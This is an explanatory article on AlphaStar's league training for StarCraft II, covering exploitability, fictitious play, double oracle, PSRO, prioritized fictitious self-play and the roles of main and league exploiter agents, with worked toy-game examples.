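# Exploiter agents and league training in AlphaStar

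## StarCraft II, self-play and the idea of exploitability

AlphaStar is a computer program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced it in January 2019 and described the finished version in *Nature* that October. It consists of three neural networks, one for each playable race. They learned first by imitating human games and then by playing against a large pool of other agents, which DeepMind called the league. DeepMind trained some agents in the league, called exploiters, specifically to find weaknesses in other agents and use them to win, so that the other agents would have to fix those weaknesses.

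It seems plausible that an agent that has survived many specialised attacks will be hard to attack. In game theory, vulnerability to attack is measured by exploitability, which is different from strength in the ordinary sense of winning most games.

AlphaStar was very strong in the ordinary sense. In December 2018 an early version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each, according to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*. That version played one race on one map and, unlike human players, could take in everything its units saw without moving a camera. A prototype that used a camera then lost a game to Komincz. The version in *Nature* also used a camera, had stricter limits on how fast it could act, and played all three races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues,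 2019) reports that this version played anonymously on the game's official online service, reached Grandmaster, the top human league, with every race, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

### The game

Two players start at different places on a map, each with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, fighting units and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both sides act at the same time rather than in turns, and a game lasts from a few minutes to an hour.

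Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which share no units. Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues describe the races in the first StarCraft game in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*. Protoss units are strong but slow and expensive to make, Zerg units are cheap and weak and come in swarms, and Terran units are versatile and fall between the two.

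In StarCraft II, a "fog of war" hides everything outside the view of a player's own units, so players have to send a unit to find out what the opponent is planning, which is called scouting (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). The opponent can kill the scout, or let it see the start of one plan and then switch to another. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes both as mind-games that hidden information makes possible.

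A player settles much of their plan in the first few minutes through the build order, the sequence in which they put up their first buildings. Good players change course when a scout discovers a threat, so Ontañón and colleagues overstate a bit when they write that the build order completely determines a player's long-term strategy. Still, early choices limit what a player can do next. Money spent on a second base is not available for soldiers, and the player may find out only minutes later, when the armies meet, whether that was a mistake.

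These commitments beat one another in a circle. A rush, a very early attack with a handful of units, beats an opponent who spent everything on economic growth. A player who built defences stops the rush, but falls behind an opponent who never attacks and spends on growth instead. Krištofík and Hanková, in *StarCraft strategy learning refinement using replay snapshotting*, sort the strategies of the first StarCraft game into these three groups and compare them to rock-paper-scissors. One notorious rush is the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player sneaks a worker across the map and builds defensive cannons beside the enemy base. It can end the game if the opponent doesn't notice, but otherwise it leaves the attacker far behind.

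Measurements support the comparison, as does players' lore. Tavares (2017), in *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games*, treated whole StarCraft programs as single strategies, had them play one another, and found that some beat each other in cycles. For the Protoss agents in AlphaStar's league, the *Nature* paper by Vinyals and colleagues reports about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors triples in which each agent beats the next at least 70% of the time. Nearly all of these triples include an exploiter, and only around 200 consist purely of main agents, which DeepMind trained to beat everybody. StarCraft therefore looks much more cyclic when exploiters are playing than it does among the main agents alone, which formed something close to a ladder, with newer agents above older ones.

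### Self-play, cycling and forgetting

Self-play is the standard way to train a program to play a two-player game without a human teacher. The agent plays a copy of itself, a learning algorithm adjusts it to win slightly more often, the improved agent becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats. The opponent is therefore always about as good as the learner. An agent that trains against a fixed weak opponent soon wins every game and has nothing left to learn from it. Self-play produced excellent programs for backgammon, chess and Go.

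Self-play assumes, however, that an agent which beats its latest version also beats all the versions before that. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) spell out this assumption in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. It holds in a transitive game. In the everyday sense, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes formal, a game is transitive if A must beat C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every agent has a single rating and the result of a match is the difference between the two agents' ratings. Under either definition, agents can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better, and it hardly matters which opponents an agent trains against.

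In rock-paper-scissors, self-play can keep changing an agent's strategy without making it better overall. An agent that favours rock switches to paper to beat rock, then to scissors to beat paper, then back to rock to beat scissors. Each change is an improvement against the previous strategy, but after three changes the agent is back where it started. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October post that accompanied the *Nature* paper, describes this as an agent "chasing its tail".

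Self-play agents can also forget. A neural network changes in response to the games it plays, so once its opponents stop playing rock, no game rewards it for keeping its answer to rock. In a game as large as StarCraft, this can happen even without a simple cycle of strategies. DeepMind's post describes a gradual narrowing in which plain reinforcement learning works on the strategies that are easiest to improve. The neglected ones look increasingly worse by comparison, and the agent drops them even though they were sound. DeepMind's January announcement mentions that cannon rushes were popular early in the league's training and that later agents discarded them. This is the kind of progress one would hope for, but an agent that starts training after cannon rushes have disappeared may never learn to look for a worker building cannons behind its base.

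Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of the kind considered here is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In StarCraft, quick, accurate control of units seems to belong mostly to the transitive part, since it helps against every opponent, while the choice of plan seems to belong largely to the cyclic part. That would explain why self-play makes some progress in StarCraft but should not be relied on alone.

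The disc game, a toy example from the same paper, shows how bad the cyclic part can be. Agents are points on a disc, and each beats the points up to half a turn away in one direction and loses to those on the other side. A learner that keeps looking for a point that beats its current position circles the disc forever. Keeping a stock of old opponents does not always help. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) tests learners that have to beat populations of various sizes on average. In most of the games that people actually play, a large enough population ends the cycling and the learner climbs to the strongest strategy, but no population is large enough to do this in the disc game.

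### Best response, Nash equilibrium, exploitability

Defining a learner's goal when strategies can't be ranked from worse to better requires some notation. Suppose two players choose from the same set of strategies, and let u(a, b) be the payoff of strategy a against strategy b, defined as the probability that a wins minus the probability that it loses. The payoff ranges from −1 to 1. One player's gain is the other's loss, so u(a, b) = −u(b, a), and a strategy gets 0 against itself. StarCraft fits this description if the choice of race counts as part of the strategy. A strategy may also be a mixture, such as rock half the time and paper half the time, and its payoff is then the average.

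The best response to a strategy is whatever scores highest against it, as paper does against rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In a symmetric game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy beats or ties every other strategy on average. Balduzzi and colleagues loosely propose it as a replacement for the best agent in games that have none. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

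The exploitability of a strategy π is what its best-responding opponent earns against it:

exploitability(π) = max over all opponents π′ of u(π′, π)

Exploitability cannot be negative, because an opponent can always copy π and average 0. It is 0 for equilibrium strategies. Always playing rock has exploitability 1, since paper wins every time. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has exploitability 0.25, since an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter.

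In rock-paper-scissors one can read the maximum off a table, but nobody can compute it in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible actions at roughly 10 to the power of 26 at every step, and a game has thousands of steps. Researchers can only train an opponent against the agent and see how well it does, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. A win shows that the agent is exploitable at least to that degree. If the opponent fails, the agent may be sound or the opponent may not have been clever enough, and this uncertainty applies to every claim that a StarCraft agent is hard to exploit.

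An agent can have a high average win rate and still be as exploitable as possible. An agent that always beats 99 of the 100 opponents in a pool and always loses to the other one has an average win rate of 99%, but its exploitability is 1, because anyone who knows about that one opponent can use it to win every game. The average also depends on which opponents are in the pool, so adding more of the kind the agent already beats raises the average.

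The Elo rating system, which comes from chess, has a related defect. It gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers, which assumes that the game is transitive. If rock, paper and scissors play each other equally often, they all end up with the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between rock and paper, even though paper always wins.

Vinyals and colleagues show the gap between rating and robustness in a smaller experiment with one map and only Protoss agents. Plain self-play produced an agent with an Elo rating of 1,519 against a set of test opponents, while fictitious self-play, which trains against a uniform mixture of all earlier versions, reached only 1,143. The researchers also measured each agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions gave it the most trouble, averaged over the course of training. This was 46%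 for self-play and 69% for fictitious self-play, so the agent with the much higher rating could not reliably beat its own past versions. This is a test for forgetting rather than for exploitability proper, because an agent's past versions are a small and rather similar group of opponents, and an unfamiliar opponent could well do more damage than any of them. But it does show that a rating can go up while something else gets worse. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating does not settle the matter either, because the online matches, against opponents who did not know whom they were facing, did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

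A strategy that is hard to exploit may also fail to exploit others. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses uniformly at random breaks even in the long run, even against someone who always plays rock. Tavares found the same trade-off when he treated the choice between StarCraft programs as a game of its own. Departing from the equilibrium to punish opponents' habits worked better against weak opponents, while the equilibrium gave protection against strong ones.

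### A game with five strategies

Extending rock-paper-scissors with two strategies shows the effect of a newly discovered exploit. The first, C, always beats rock, paper and scissors. The second, G, always beats C but has a payoff of −0.2 against each of the original three, meaning it wins 40% of games and loses 60%. The table gives the row strategy's payoff against the column strategy.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | C | G |
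|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| G | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |

In StarCraft, C could be a dangerous early attack that nobody has seen before, and G could be the habit of scouting for it and keeping a few defenders at home. This habit puts the player at a slight disadvantage in every game where the attack does not come.

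As long as nobody knows C, the uniform mixture of rock, paper and scissors is unexploitable. The three old strategies earn 0 against it and G earns −0.2. G looks like a mistake because it loses to everything else anyone has played, so a learner rewarded for winning will discard it. When somebody finds C, which earns 1 against the uniform mixture, the mixture's exploitability jumps from 0 to 1, the worst possible value, even though the mixture itself hasn't changed.

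The new equilibrium has to balance three things: the old mixture, which we can treat as a single strategy M because rock, paper and scissors stand in the same relation to C and G, and then C and G themselves. Call their probabilities m, c and g. For none of them to gain an advantage, each must earn exactly 0 against the whole:

- M loses 1 to C and wins 0.2 from G, so 0.2g − c = 0.
- C wins 1 from M and loses 1 to G, so m − g = 0.
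- G loses 0.2 to M and wins 1 from C, so c − 0.2m = 0.

So g equals m, and c is a fifth of m. Since the three add up to 1, m and g are each 5/11 and c is 1/11. Rock, paper and scissors each get 5/33, about 15%, down from a third.

The exploit, C, appears in only one game out of eleven, but it changes the rest of the equilibrium. G, which was worthless before, now makes up nearly half of sound play, and the old mixture of rock, paper and scissors has lost more than half its share. C remains in the equilibrium only because, without it, an opponent could go back to rock, paper and scissors and win 0.2 each time he met G.

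The effect is stronger when guarding against C is less of a disadvantage against the old strategies. If G loses only 0.02 to them instead of 0.2, the same equations give C a probability of just under 1% and G still about 49.5%. Sound players then use C in about one game in a hundred, but the threat of it is why they play G in about half their games. Counting how often each strategy is played could therefore make C look unimportant.

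The five strategies also show that average payoff can differ from worst-case payoff. The next table lists each strategy's exploitability and its average payoff when it meets all five equally often.

| | Average payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper or scissors | −0.16 | 1 |
| Old uniform mixture | −0.16 | 1 |
| C | 0.40 | 1 |
| G | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| New equilibrium | 0 | 0 |

C would win a tournament among these entrants because it has the highest average win rate, 70%, even though G beats it every time. The equilibrium, which nobody can exploit, has a middling average score of zero.

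All of this arithmetic assumes that C is in the table. An equilibrium covers only the strategies on the list, and calculating it more carefully does not add new ones. Tavares met this limit in practice with MegaBot, a program that learned which of three existing StarCraft programs to use against each opponent. It did better than any of the three alone, but it could not get far against the strongest competitors because none of the three could beat them. Balduzzi and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that appears to be dominated may always belong to a cycle that one has only partly observed, as G did before C was added.

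In the toy game, C would be easy to find by trying every strategy. In StarCraft, an agent has to carry C out over thousands of steps, and a clumsy first attempt will usually lose. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and win less often, so ordinary trial and error leads it back to ground units, even if skilful use of aircraft would have beaten everything it knows. Similarly, an agent that already wins with rock, paper and scissors is unlikely to keep trying C through the bad early attempts.

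## From fictitious play to prioritized opponent selection

A learner that trains only against its latest opponent can keep cycling through the same strategies, so it makes sense to have it play earlier opponents as well. The hard part is deciding how often to play each one. Game theorists worked on a version of this problem seventy years before AlphaStar. The league uses their basic scheme, but without most of the conditions under which they could prove that it works.

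### Fictitious play and its average

George W. Brown described the oldest of these methods, fictitious play, in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 paper. Two players play the same game repeatedly. In each round, each player treats all of the opponent's past moves as a mixed strategy and picks the single strategy that does best against it. For example, if the opponent has played rock six times and paper four times, the player assumes a mixture of 60% rock and 40% paper and replies with paper.

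Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors. Both start with rock and, when two replies are equally good, switch to the one they have not just played. They play rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, then keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors in runs of three. After 12 rounds, each has played rock 4 times, paper 5 times and scissors 3 times. Someone who knew these proportions could gain an average of only 1/12 of a point per game against them, and after 100 rounds only 1/100. The average of their play becomes hard to exploit, but the right reply still beats the move they make in any particular round.

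Brown conjectured that this always works, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved it for every finite two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Over the rounds, the payoff that each player's accumulated mixture guarantees approaches the value of the game, which is what that player would get in equilibrium. The proof requires an exact best response in every round. Its bound on the number of rounds needed grows enormously with the number of strategies, because Robinson argued by induction, building the bound for each table of strategies from the bounds for its smaller subtables.

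Fictitious play in this form is impractical for a game with many moves, because the table needs a row for every complete plan a player might follow. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, proposed two alternatives. The first updates a player's behaviour situation by situation, so the computation per round grows linearly with the number of situations in the game instead of exponentially. They proved that it matches ordinary fictitious play and so converges under the same conditions, but it still has to visit every situation in every round. The second, fictitious self-play (FSP), learns from sampled games instead. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to the opponents' average strategy, and a separate model learns the player's own average strategy by imitating its past behaviour. In their poker experiments, the methods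 came close to an equilibrium.

FSP relies on a result by Leslie and Collins (2006), who showed that fictitious play can tolerate imperfect best responses as long as the errors shrink to zero over time. Heinrich and colleagues explain why a learning algorithm might manage this. The average strategy changes less and less as the rounds accumulate, so an old response remains nearly as good as it was. If a response falls short of the best possible by ε, and the next round gives the newest strategy a weight of α in the average, then the old response falls short of the new best by at most

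ε + α(R − ε)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoff. With payoffs from −1 to 1, an error of 0.1 and a weight of 1/100, the error can grow to 0.119 at most. The learner then has to make up 0.019 to stay level, and a bit more to make progress. The bound shows that the task is manageable, but it does not show that any particular learning algorithm will succeed at it.

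Vinyals and colleagues use the name FSP for a simpler method. Their agent plays against frozen copies of its earlier versions, each chosen with equal probability, and no second model learns to imitate their average strategy. Playing that average strategy would require drawing one of the frozen copies at random before each game.

### Solving a short list and extending it

Fictitious play gives a clumsy early strategy the same weight as a good recent one, so bad strategies take a long time to fade from the average. The double oracle method instead calculates which strategies deserve weight. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) developed it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for a robot that has to cross a building without spending much time in view of hidden sensors. The robot has a huge number of possible paths and the adversary can place the sensors in many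 ways, but most of these options are irrelevant. The method therefore keeps a short list of strategies for each side and adds to it only when an oracle finds a better one. The oracle is a procedure that searches the whole game for the best response to any mixture of the opponent's strategies.

The five-strategy game from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose the list contains only rock, paper and scissors. Since the game is symmetric, one list can serve both players. An iteration then goes as follows:

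1. Solve the game as if the listed strategies were the only ones. The equilibrium is one third each.
2. Ask the oracle for the best response to that mixture among all five strategies. Rock, paper and scissors earn 0 against it, G earns −0.2 and C earns 1, so the oracle returns C.
3. Compare the oracle's payoff with the value of the game. C earned 1, so the current mixture is as exploitable as it could be.
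4. Add C to the list and start again.

The complete run takes three iterations.

| Iteration | Strategies on the list | Equilibrium of the list | Best response in the full game | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | C | 1 |
| 2 | The same and C | Always C | G | 1 |
| 3 | All five | 5/33 each for rock, paper and scissors, 1/11 for C, 5/11 for G | Nothing does better than 0 | 0 |

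G is added only because C is already on the list. The run also shows that the method need not improve steadily. The second iteration's equilibrium is to always attack with C, which is no harder to exploit than the mixture it replaced.

McMahan and colleagues proved that the method reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. The list of strategies must eventually stop growing, because the game has only finitely many. The oracle then returns only strategies already on the list. A player cannot gain by switching to one of these, because the list's equilibrium already protects against them. They are also the best responses in the whole game, so no other strategy would help either.

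In the robot problem, the list stopped growing early. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the method needed 30 iterations and about 18 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took more than two hours, partly because the computer ran low on memory. Such a saving is not guaranteed. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the list may have to include every strategy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses all three moves.

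The proof depends on the oracle being exact. McMahan and colleagues had an exact oracle for the robot, a standard shortest-path algorithm. If the oracle in the first iteration above had failed to find C, it would have returned nothing better than rock, paper or scissors, and the procedure would have stopped and reported the uniform mixture as an equilibrium. The procedure stops in the same way whether no better strategy exists or the oracle has failed to find one.

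Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the exact oracle with deep reinforcement learning. In their method, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), each strategy on the list is a neural network that can play a complete game. The networks play one another to fill in a table of average results, and a solver uses the table to compute a mixture of opponents. A new network trains against opponents drawn from that mixture until it is roughly a best response to it. The new network then joins the list and plays the others to fill in its own row of the table.

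PSRO leaves open which mixture to train against, and several older methods turn out to be particular choices:

| Mixture of opponents | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only the opponent that is still learning | Independent learning, of which self-play is a case |
| Only the latest frozen opponent | Iterated best response |
| All frozen opponents equally | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

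Lanctot and colleagues objected that fictitious play doesn't account for how good the opponents are, and that a response to an equilibrium mixture may fail in situations the mixture never produces. In the second iteration of the example, a network trained against "always C" would never face rock. As a compromise, they gave every opponent on the list at least a small probability, even those outside the equilibrium mixture.

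According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), PSRO converges to an equilibrium as long as new strategies keep joining each player's list. In a finite game, that is close to saying that PSRO will reach an equilibrium by eventually listing every strategy. This guarantee is no help in a game the size of StarCraft unless the new strategies are good, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning cannot promise a good best response, especially in complex tasks. The theory also applies mainly to two-player zero-sum games, which include two-player StarCraft matches, and *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees fail outside this class.

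PSRO also requires a lot of computation. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games played to fill in the table as the main source of this computation. AlphaStar's league ended with almost 900 players, or about 400,000 pairings.

### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Vinyals and colleagues describe PSRO as related to league training, but say the league sets its own particular targets for the approximate best responses. One of these targets comes from prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), a rule for choosing opponents that replaces the uniform mixture of FSP. They argue that as the league fills up with old players, a strong agent facing a uniform mixture beats most of them nearly every time and learns almost nothing from those games.

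PFSP chooses opponents according to how often the learner beats them. When agent A needs an opponent, it gets player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / sum over all candidates D of f(P[A beats D])

where P[A beats B] is the current estimate of A's win rate against B, and f turns a win rate into a weight. There are two versions of f:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The default is f_hard, which gives the most weight to the opponents that A beats least often and no games to opponents that A always beats. The positive number p sets how strongly f_hard favors the hardest opponents. With f_var, the weight is highest for opponents that A beats half the time and falls to zero for those it always or never beats, so A mostly plays opponents of about its own strength. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f_var, since an agent that loses every game to a much stronger opponent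 has no wins to learn from.

Suppose the league has 100 players, and the agent beats 99 of them 95% of the time. It has never beaten the last one, an exploiter with an unusual attack. Under uniform FSP, the agent meets the exploiter in 1% of its games. With f_hard and p = 2, each ordinary player has a weight of 0.05² = 0.0025, so the 99 together have 0.2475, while the exploiter has a weight of 1. The agent therefore meets the exploiter in 1/1.2475, or about 80%, of its games. The next table shows how this share changes as the agent learns to counter the attack.

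| Agent's win rate against the exploiter | FSP | f_hard, p = 1 | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 17% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The league matches an agent against an exploiter more often only while the agent struggles to beat it. If the agent later forgets its defence, its win rate falls and it plays the exploiter more often again. This requires up-to-date win-rate estimates, but an agent that no longer plays an opponent produces no new results against it. The league therefore ran additional games purely to keep the estimates current.

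These proportions change what the agent learns. A more careful opening might raise its win rate against the exploiter from 0 to 50% but lower its win rate against each of the other 99 players from 95% to 94%. Under FSP, the agent's average win rate would gain half a percentage point from the exploiter and lose almost a full point from the other players, so training discourages the opening. Under f_hard with p = 2, the weighted average would gain about 40 points and lose about 0.2, so training strongly favours it.

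Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation of max–min optimization, whereas FSP amounts to max–average. An agent that maximizes its average result across the league can neglect a rare opponent that always beats it, while a max–min agent maximizes its result against its worst opponent. With f_hard, the agent still maximizes an average, but one weighted heavily towards its worst opponents. Raising p increases this weighting until only the single hardest opponent counts. The researchers argue for PFSP on the grounds that exploits are strong but rare, and that an agent facing a uniform mixture of opponents could ignore them.

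In the full league, main agents played 50% of their games using PFSP against all past players and 35% as self-play against current main agents. The remaining 15% used PFSP against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. If no such opponents existed, the agents used these games for more self-play.

### Where the league leaves the theory

League training has no convergence proof. Vinyals and colleagues cite the proof for fictitious play but change the method in ways that violate its assumptions.

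The best responses are only approximate. Leslie and Collins require the errors to shrink to zero, but measuring them would require knowing the true best response, which is out of reach in StarCraft. The league also froze a copy of each main agent every 2 billion training steps, regardless of how good the agent was or whether its training had settled. And the agents were not trained purely to find a best response, because their objective included more than win rate. Training penalized them for departing from the network that imitated human players, and main agents received extra rewards in some games for following a human build order. The researchers had good reason to use human data, since the agents hardly learned to play without it.

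PFSP's mixture of opponents is also a heuristic, based on the learner's own win rates and not on how the other players do against one another. The league kept an estimate of how every player did against every other, so the researchers could have chosen opponents by calculating an equilibrium, as in double oracle. They did calculate one to analyse the league.

Suppose the league in the five-strategy game consists of rock, paper, scissors, C and G, and the agent has already found the equilibrium mixture. It wins half its games against each of the five, so f_hard and f_var both weight them equally. But the best reply to an equal mixture of the five is C, with a payoff of 0.4. PFSP therefore pulls the agent away from a strategy that no opponent can exploit and towards one that loses every game to G. As the agent plays C more often, it loses more to G, so G gets more weight and pulls the agent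 back.

With p = 2, these forces balance when the agent plays G about 53% of the time, C about 34%, and the three old strategies about 12% between them. At that point, PFSP happens to draw the five opponents in their equilibrium proportions, so no change of strategy would raise the agent's win rate. Yet an opponent who always plays G beats this agent 66% of the time. With p = 10, the same calculation gives about 53%. So f_hard approximates max–min play more closely as p rises, but the approximation can be rough at p = 2. A high p also has a drawback in real training, because the agent then spends nearly all its games on opponents it can barely beat.

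The most basic departure from fictitious play is that DeepMind entered the final main agent for each race on the public server, rather than drawing one of AlphaStar's past versions at random before each game. Robinson's proof applies to the average of all past strategies. In the rock-paper-scissors example, that average became nearly unexploitable while the latest move stayed fully exploitable. A neural network can vary its play from game to game, so the final agent need not be as predictable as a player who always chooses rock. But nothing in the training ensures that it varies its play in the right proportions.

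Vinyals and colleagues have evidence that this mattered less in practice than it might have. They calculated the equilibrium of the league at different points in training, and it put most of its weight on recent players. If newer agents beat older ones, mixing in the old ones would only weaken the result, so it is reasonable to use the latest. However, this calculation covers only players in the league, so a strategy that none of them played could still beat the final agent.

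### Self-play, FSP and PFSP compared

PFSP has no proof behind it, so the case for it rests on experiments. Besides the self-play and FSP agents, Vinyals and colleagues trained one agent with PFSP and one with an even mix of PFSP and self-play, in the same smaller setting and with a limit of 10 billion training steps. They rated each agent against a fixed set of test opponents: 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, such as a cannon rush, plus early main agents and league exploiters from the full league. The last column measures forgetting as before, by the agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against.

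| Opponents during training | Elo against test agents | Minimum win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play gets a high rating because it makes good use of a limited number of games. Every game is close and rewards small improvements in controlling units or running the economy, which help against almost anyone, including test opponents the agent has never played. FSP spreads its games over all past versions of the agent. Once there are 100 of them, only one game in a hundred is against the newest, and many of the others are easy wins. On the researchers' rating scale, the 376-point gap between the two methods means that the self-play agent should score about 72% against the FSP agent.

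Self-play's reliance on the current agent is also why it forgets, since no game rewards a defence against attacks that this agent has dropped.

PFSP gains 130 points over FSP, which is consistent with the claim that uniform sampling wastes games, but it still trails self-play by 246. Even the hardest frozen player does not improve as the learner does. Combining PFSP with self-play gives the best figure in both columns. The combination is only 21 points above self-play alone, enough to predict a score of about 51% in a direct match, but it raises the minimum win rate from 46% to 71%. It gains 267 points over PFSP alone and hardly changes the minimum. Self-play therefore seems to provide most of the strength, while PFSP mostly helps the agent keep beating earlier players.

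Vinyals and colleagues based each rating on 11,000 games, but they give a single figure per method with no spread across repeated training runs, so the smallest differences are not very reliable. The one-point difference between FSP and PFSP in the second column could easily be noise. Such a small difference also suggests that the uniform mixture already prevents most forgetting of this kind. In a further comparison, PFSP did better than FSP on every measure the researchers tried, including how well the trained population resisted exploitation by the other population.

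These experiments used only main agents, so PFSP was choosing among past versions of agents that were all trying to beat every opponent. The experiments therefore did not test what PFSP does best in the example of the 99 players and the exploiter, which is to find a rare, specialised opponent and make the agent play it until the agent learns to beat it.

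## Main exploiters and league exploiters: what each is trained to do

PFSP can make an agent practise against a rare attack only if some player in the league already uses it. Main agents seldom use such attacks, because they drop those that work against only a few opponents. DeepMind therefore gave most agents in the league a narrower task than winning in general.

### Three types of agent

Every agent in the league has the same kind of neural network, learns with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and starts from the supervised agent, a network trained to imitate human replays. Vinyals and colleagues list three differences between the types of agent: whom they play, when the league saves a frozen copy of them as a new player, and how likely they are to restart from the supervised agent afterwards.

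| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 50% PFSP over all past players, 35% current main agents, 15% PFSP over past main exploiters and forgotten main players | Current main agents, or their past copies while it rarely wins | PFSP over all past players |
| When the league saves a copy | Every 2 billion training steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
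| Restart from the supervised agent after a copy | Never | Always | 25% chance |

Main exploiters are trained to find weaknesses in the three main agents, one for each race, while league exploiters are trained to find strategies that no player in the league can beat. No main exploiter trains against a league exploiter, so no agent in the league is trained specifically to find the league exploiters' weaknesses. DeepMind did not need to fix those weaknesses because it never intended to enter a league exploiter in a match.

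Vinyals and colleagues' account of the rewards implies a fourth difference between the types, although they say the types differ *only* in these three respects. They describe giving main agents extra reward in some games for following a strategy statistic z, a summary of the build order and units from a human game, but do not mention this reward for exploiters. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), which describes a later StarCraft program, also calls AlphaStar's exploiters "unconditioned", meaning that nobody told them which strategy to try. An exploiter had to discover its attack, though it began with what the supervised agent had learned from humans.

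The paper is inconsistent about whom main exploiters play. In the main text, they play only the current main agents. The Methods section adds an easier curriculum, in which a main exploiter plays past copies of the main agents "half of the time, and if" its chance of winning is below 20%. This could mean half of all its games plus every game while its chance is below 20%, or half of its games but only while its chance is that low.

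Other programmers who rebuilt the league had to pick one reading. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, part of an open-source reinforcement learning library, leaves out the "half of the time". Its main exploiter picks a main agent at random and checks its own win rate against it. If the win rate reaches a set minimum, the two play. Otherwise the exploiter plays a past copy of the same main agent, chosen with f_var. This is one group's reading of the rule, and DeepMind's own program may have worked differently. On any of these readings, though, the exploiter practises on old copies while it is weak and must beat the current main agents to pass the 70% test.

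### The life of a main exploiter

A Protoss main exploiter that restarts from the supervised agent about halfway through the league's training plays like a decent amateur, and its opponents are far better. On the public server, the supervised Protoss agent was rated 3,607, and the main agent at the end of training was rated 6,275. The formula that Vinyals and colleagues used to compute these ratings predicts that the weaker agent would win about one game in a million. The formula is unreliable for a gap this large, but the restarted exploiter would clearly have almost no wins to learn from.

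This is why the exploiter starts with past copies. If it wins 50% of its games against a very early copy of a main agent, 20% against a later one and 1% against a recent one, the weights under f_var are 0.25, 0.16 and about 0.01. It therefore plays 60% of its practice games against the early copy, 38% against the later one and 2% against the recent one. As the exploiter improves, the early copy becomes too easy and its weight falls, so the exploiter plays harder copies more often.

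Suppose the main agents have stopped checking for cannon rushes because no agent in the league uses them any more. The supervised agent sometimes builds cannons near the enemy base, as some of the humans it imitated did. In the exploiter's practice games, these attempts win slightly more often than its other openings, so reinforcement learning makes them more frequent, and the exploiter gets better at hiding the worker and placing the cannons. Once it wins more than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it has enough successes to learn from and can train against those agents directly.

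A main agent would probably have dropped this attack after a few clumsy attempts, because they would have made it lose games it normally won. The exploiter was already losing almost every game, so the attempts could hardly lower its win rate. It also did not play the opponents outside its narrow pool that would have punished the attack.

The main agents train only against frozen players and other current main agents, so they never face an exploiter that is still learning. The exploiter can therefore develop its attack for up to 4 billion steps before any main agent starts practising a defence to it. During that time, the main agents keep changing in response to their other games, and one of them may fix the weakness by accident.

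The exploiter passes the test when it wins more than 70% of its games against each of the Terran, Protoss and Zerg main agents. If the cannon rush always beat the Protoss and Zerg agents but won only half of the games against the Terran agent, the exploiter would have to improve the rush or wait for the deadline. Whether the exploiter passes or reaches the deadline, the league saves a copy of it, and the exploiter then starts again from the supervised agent.

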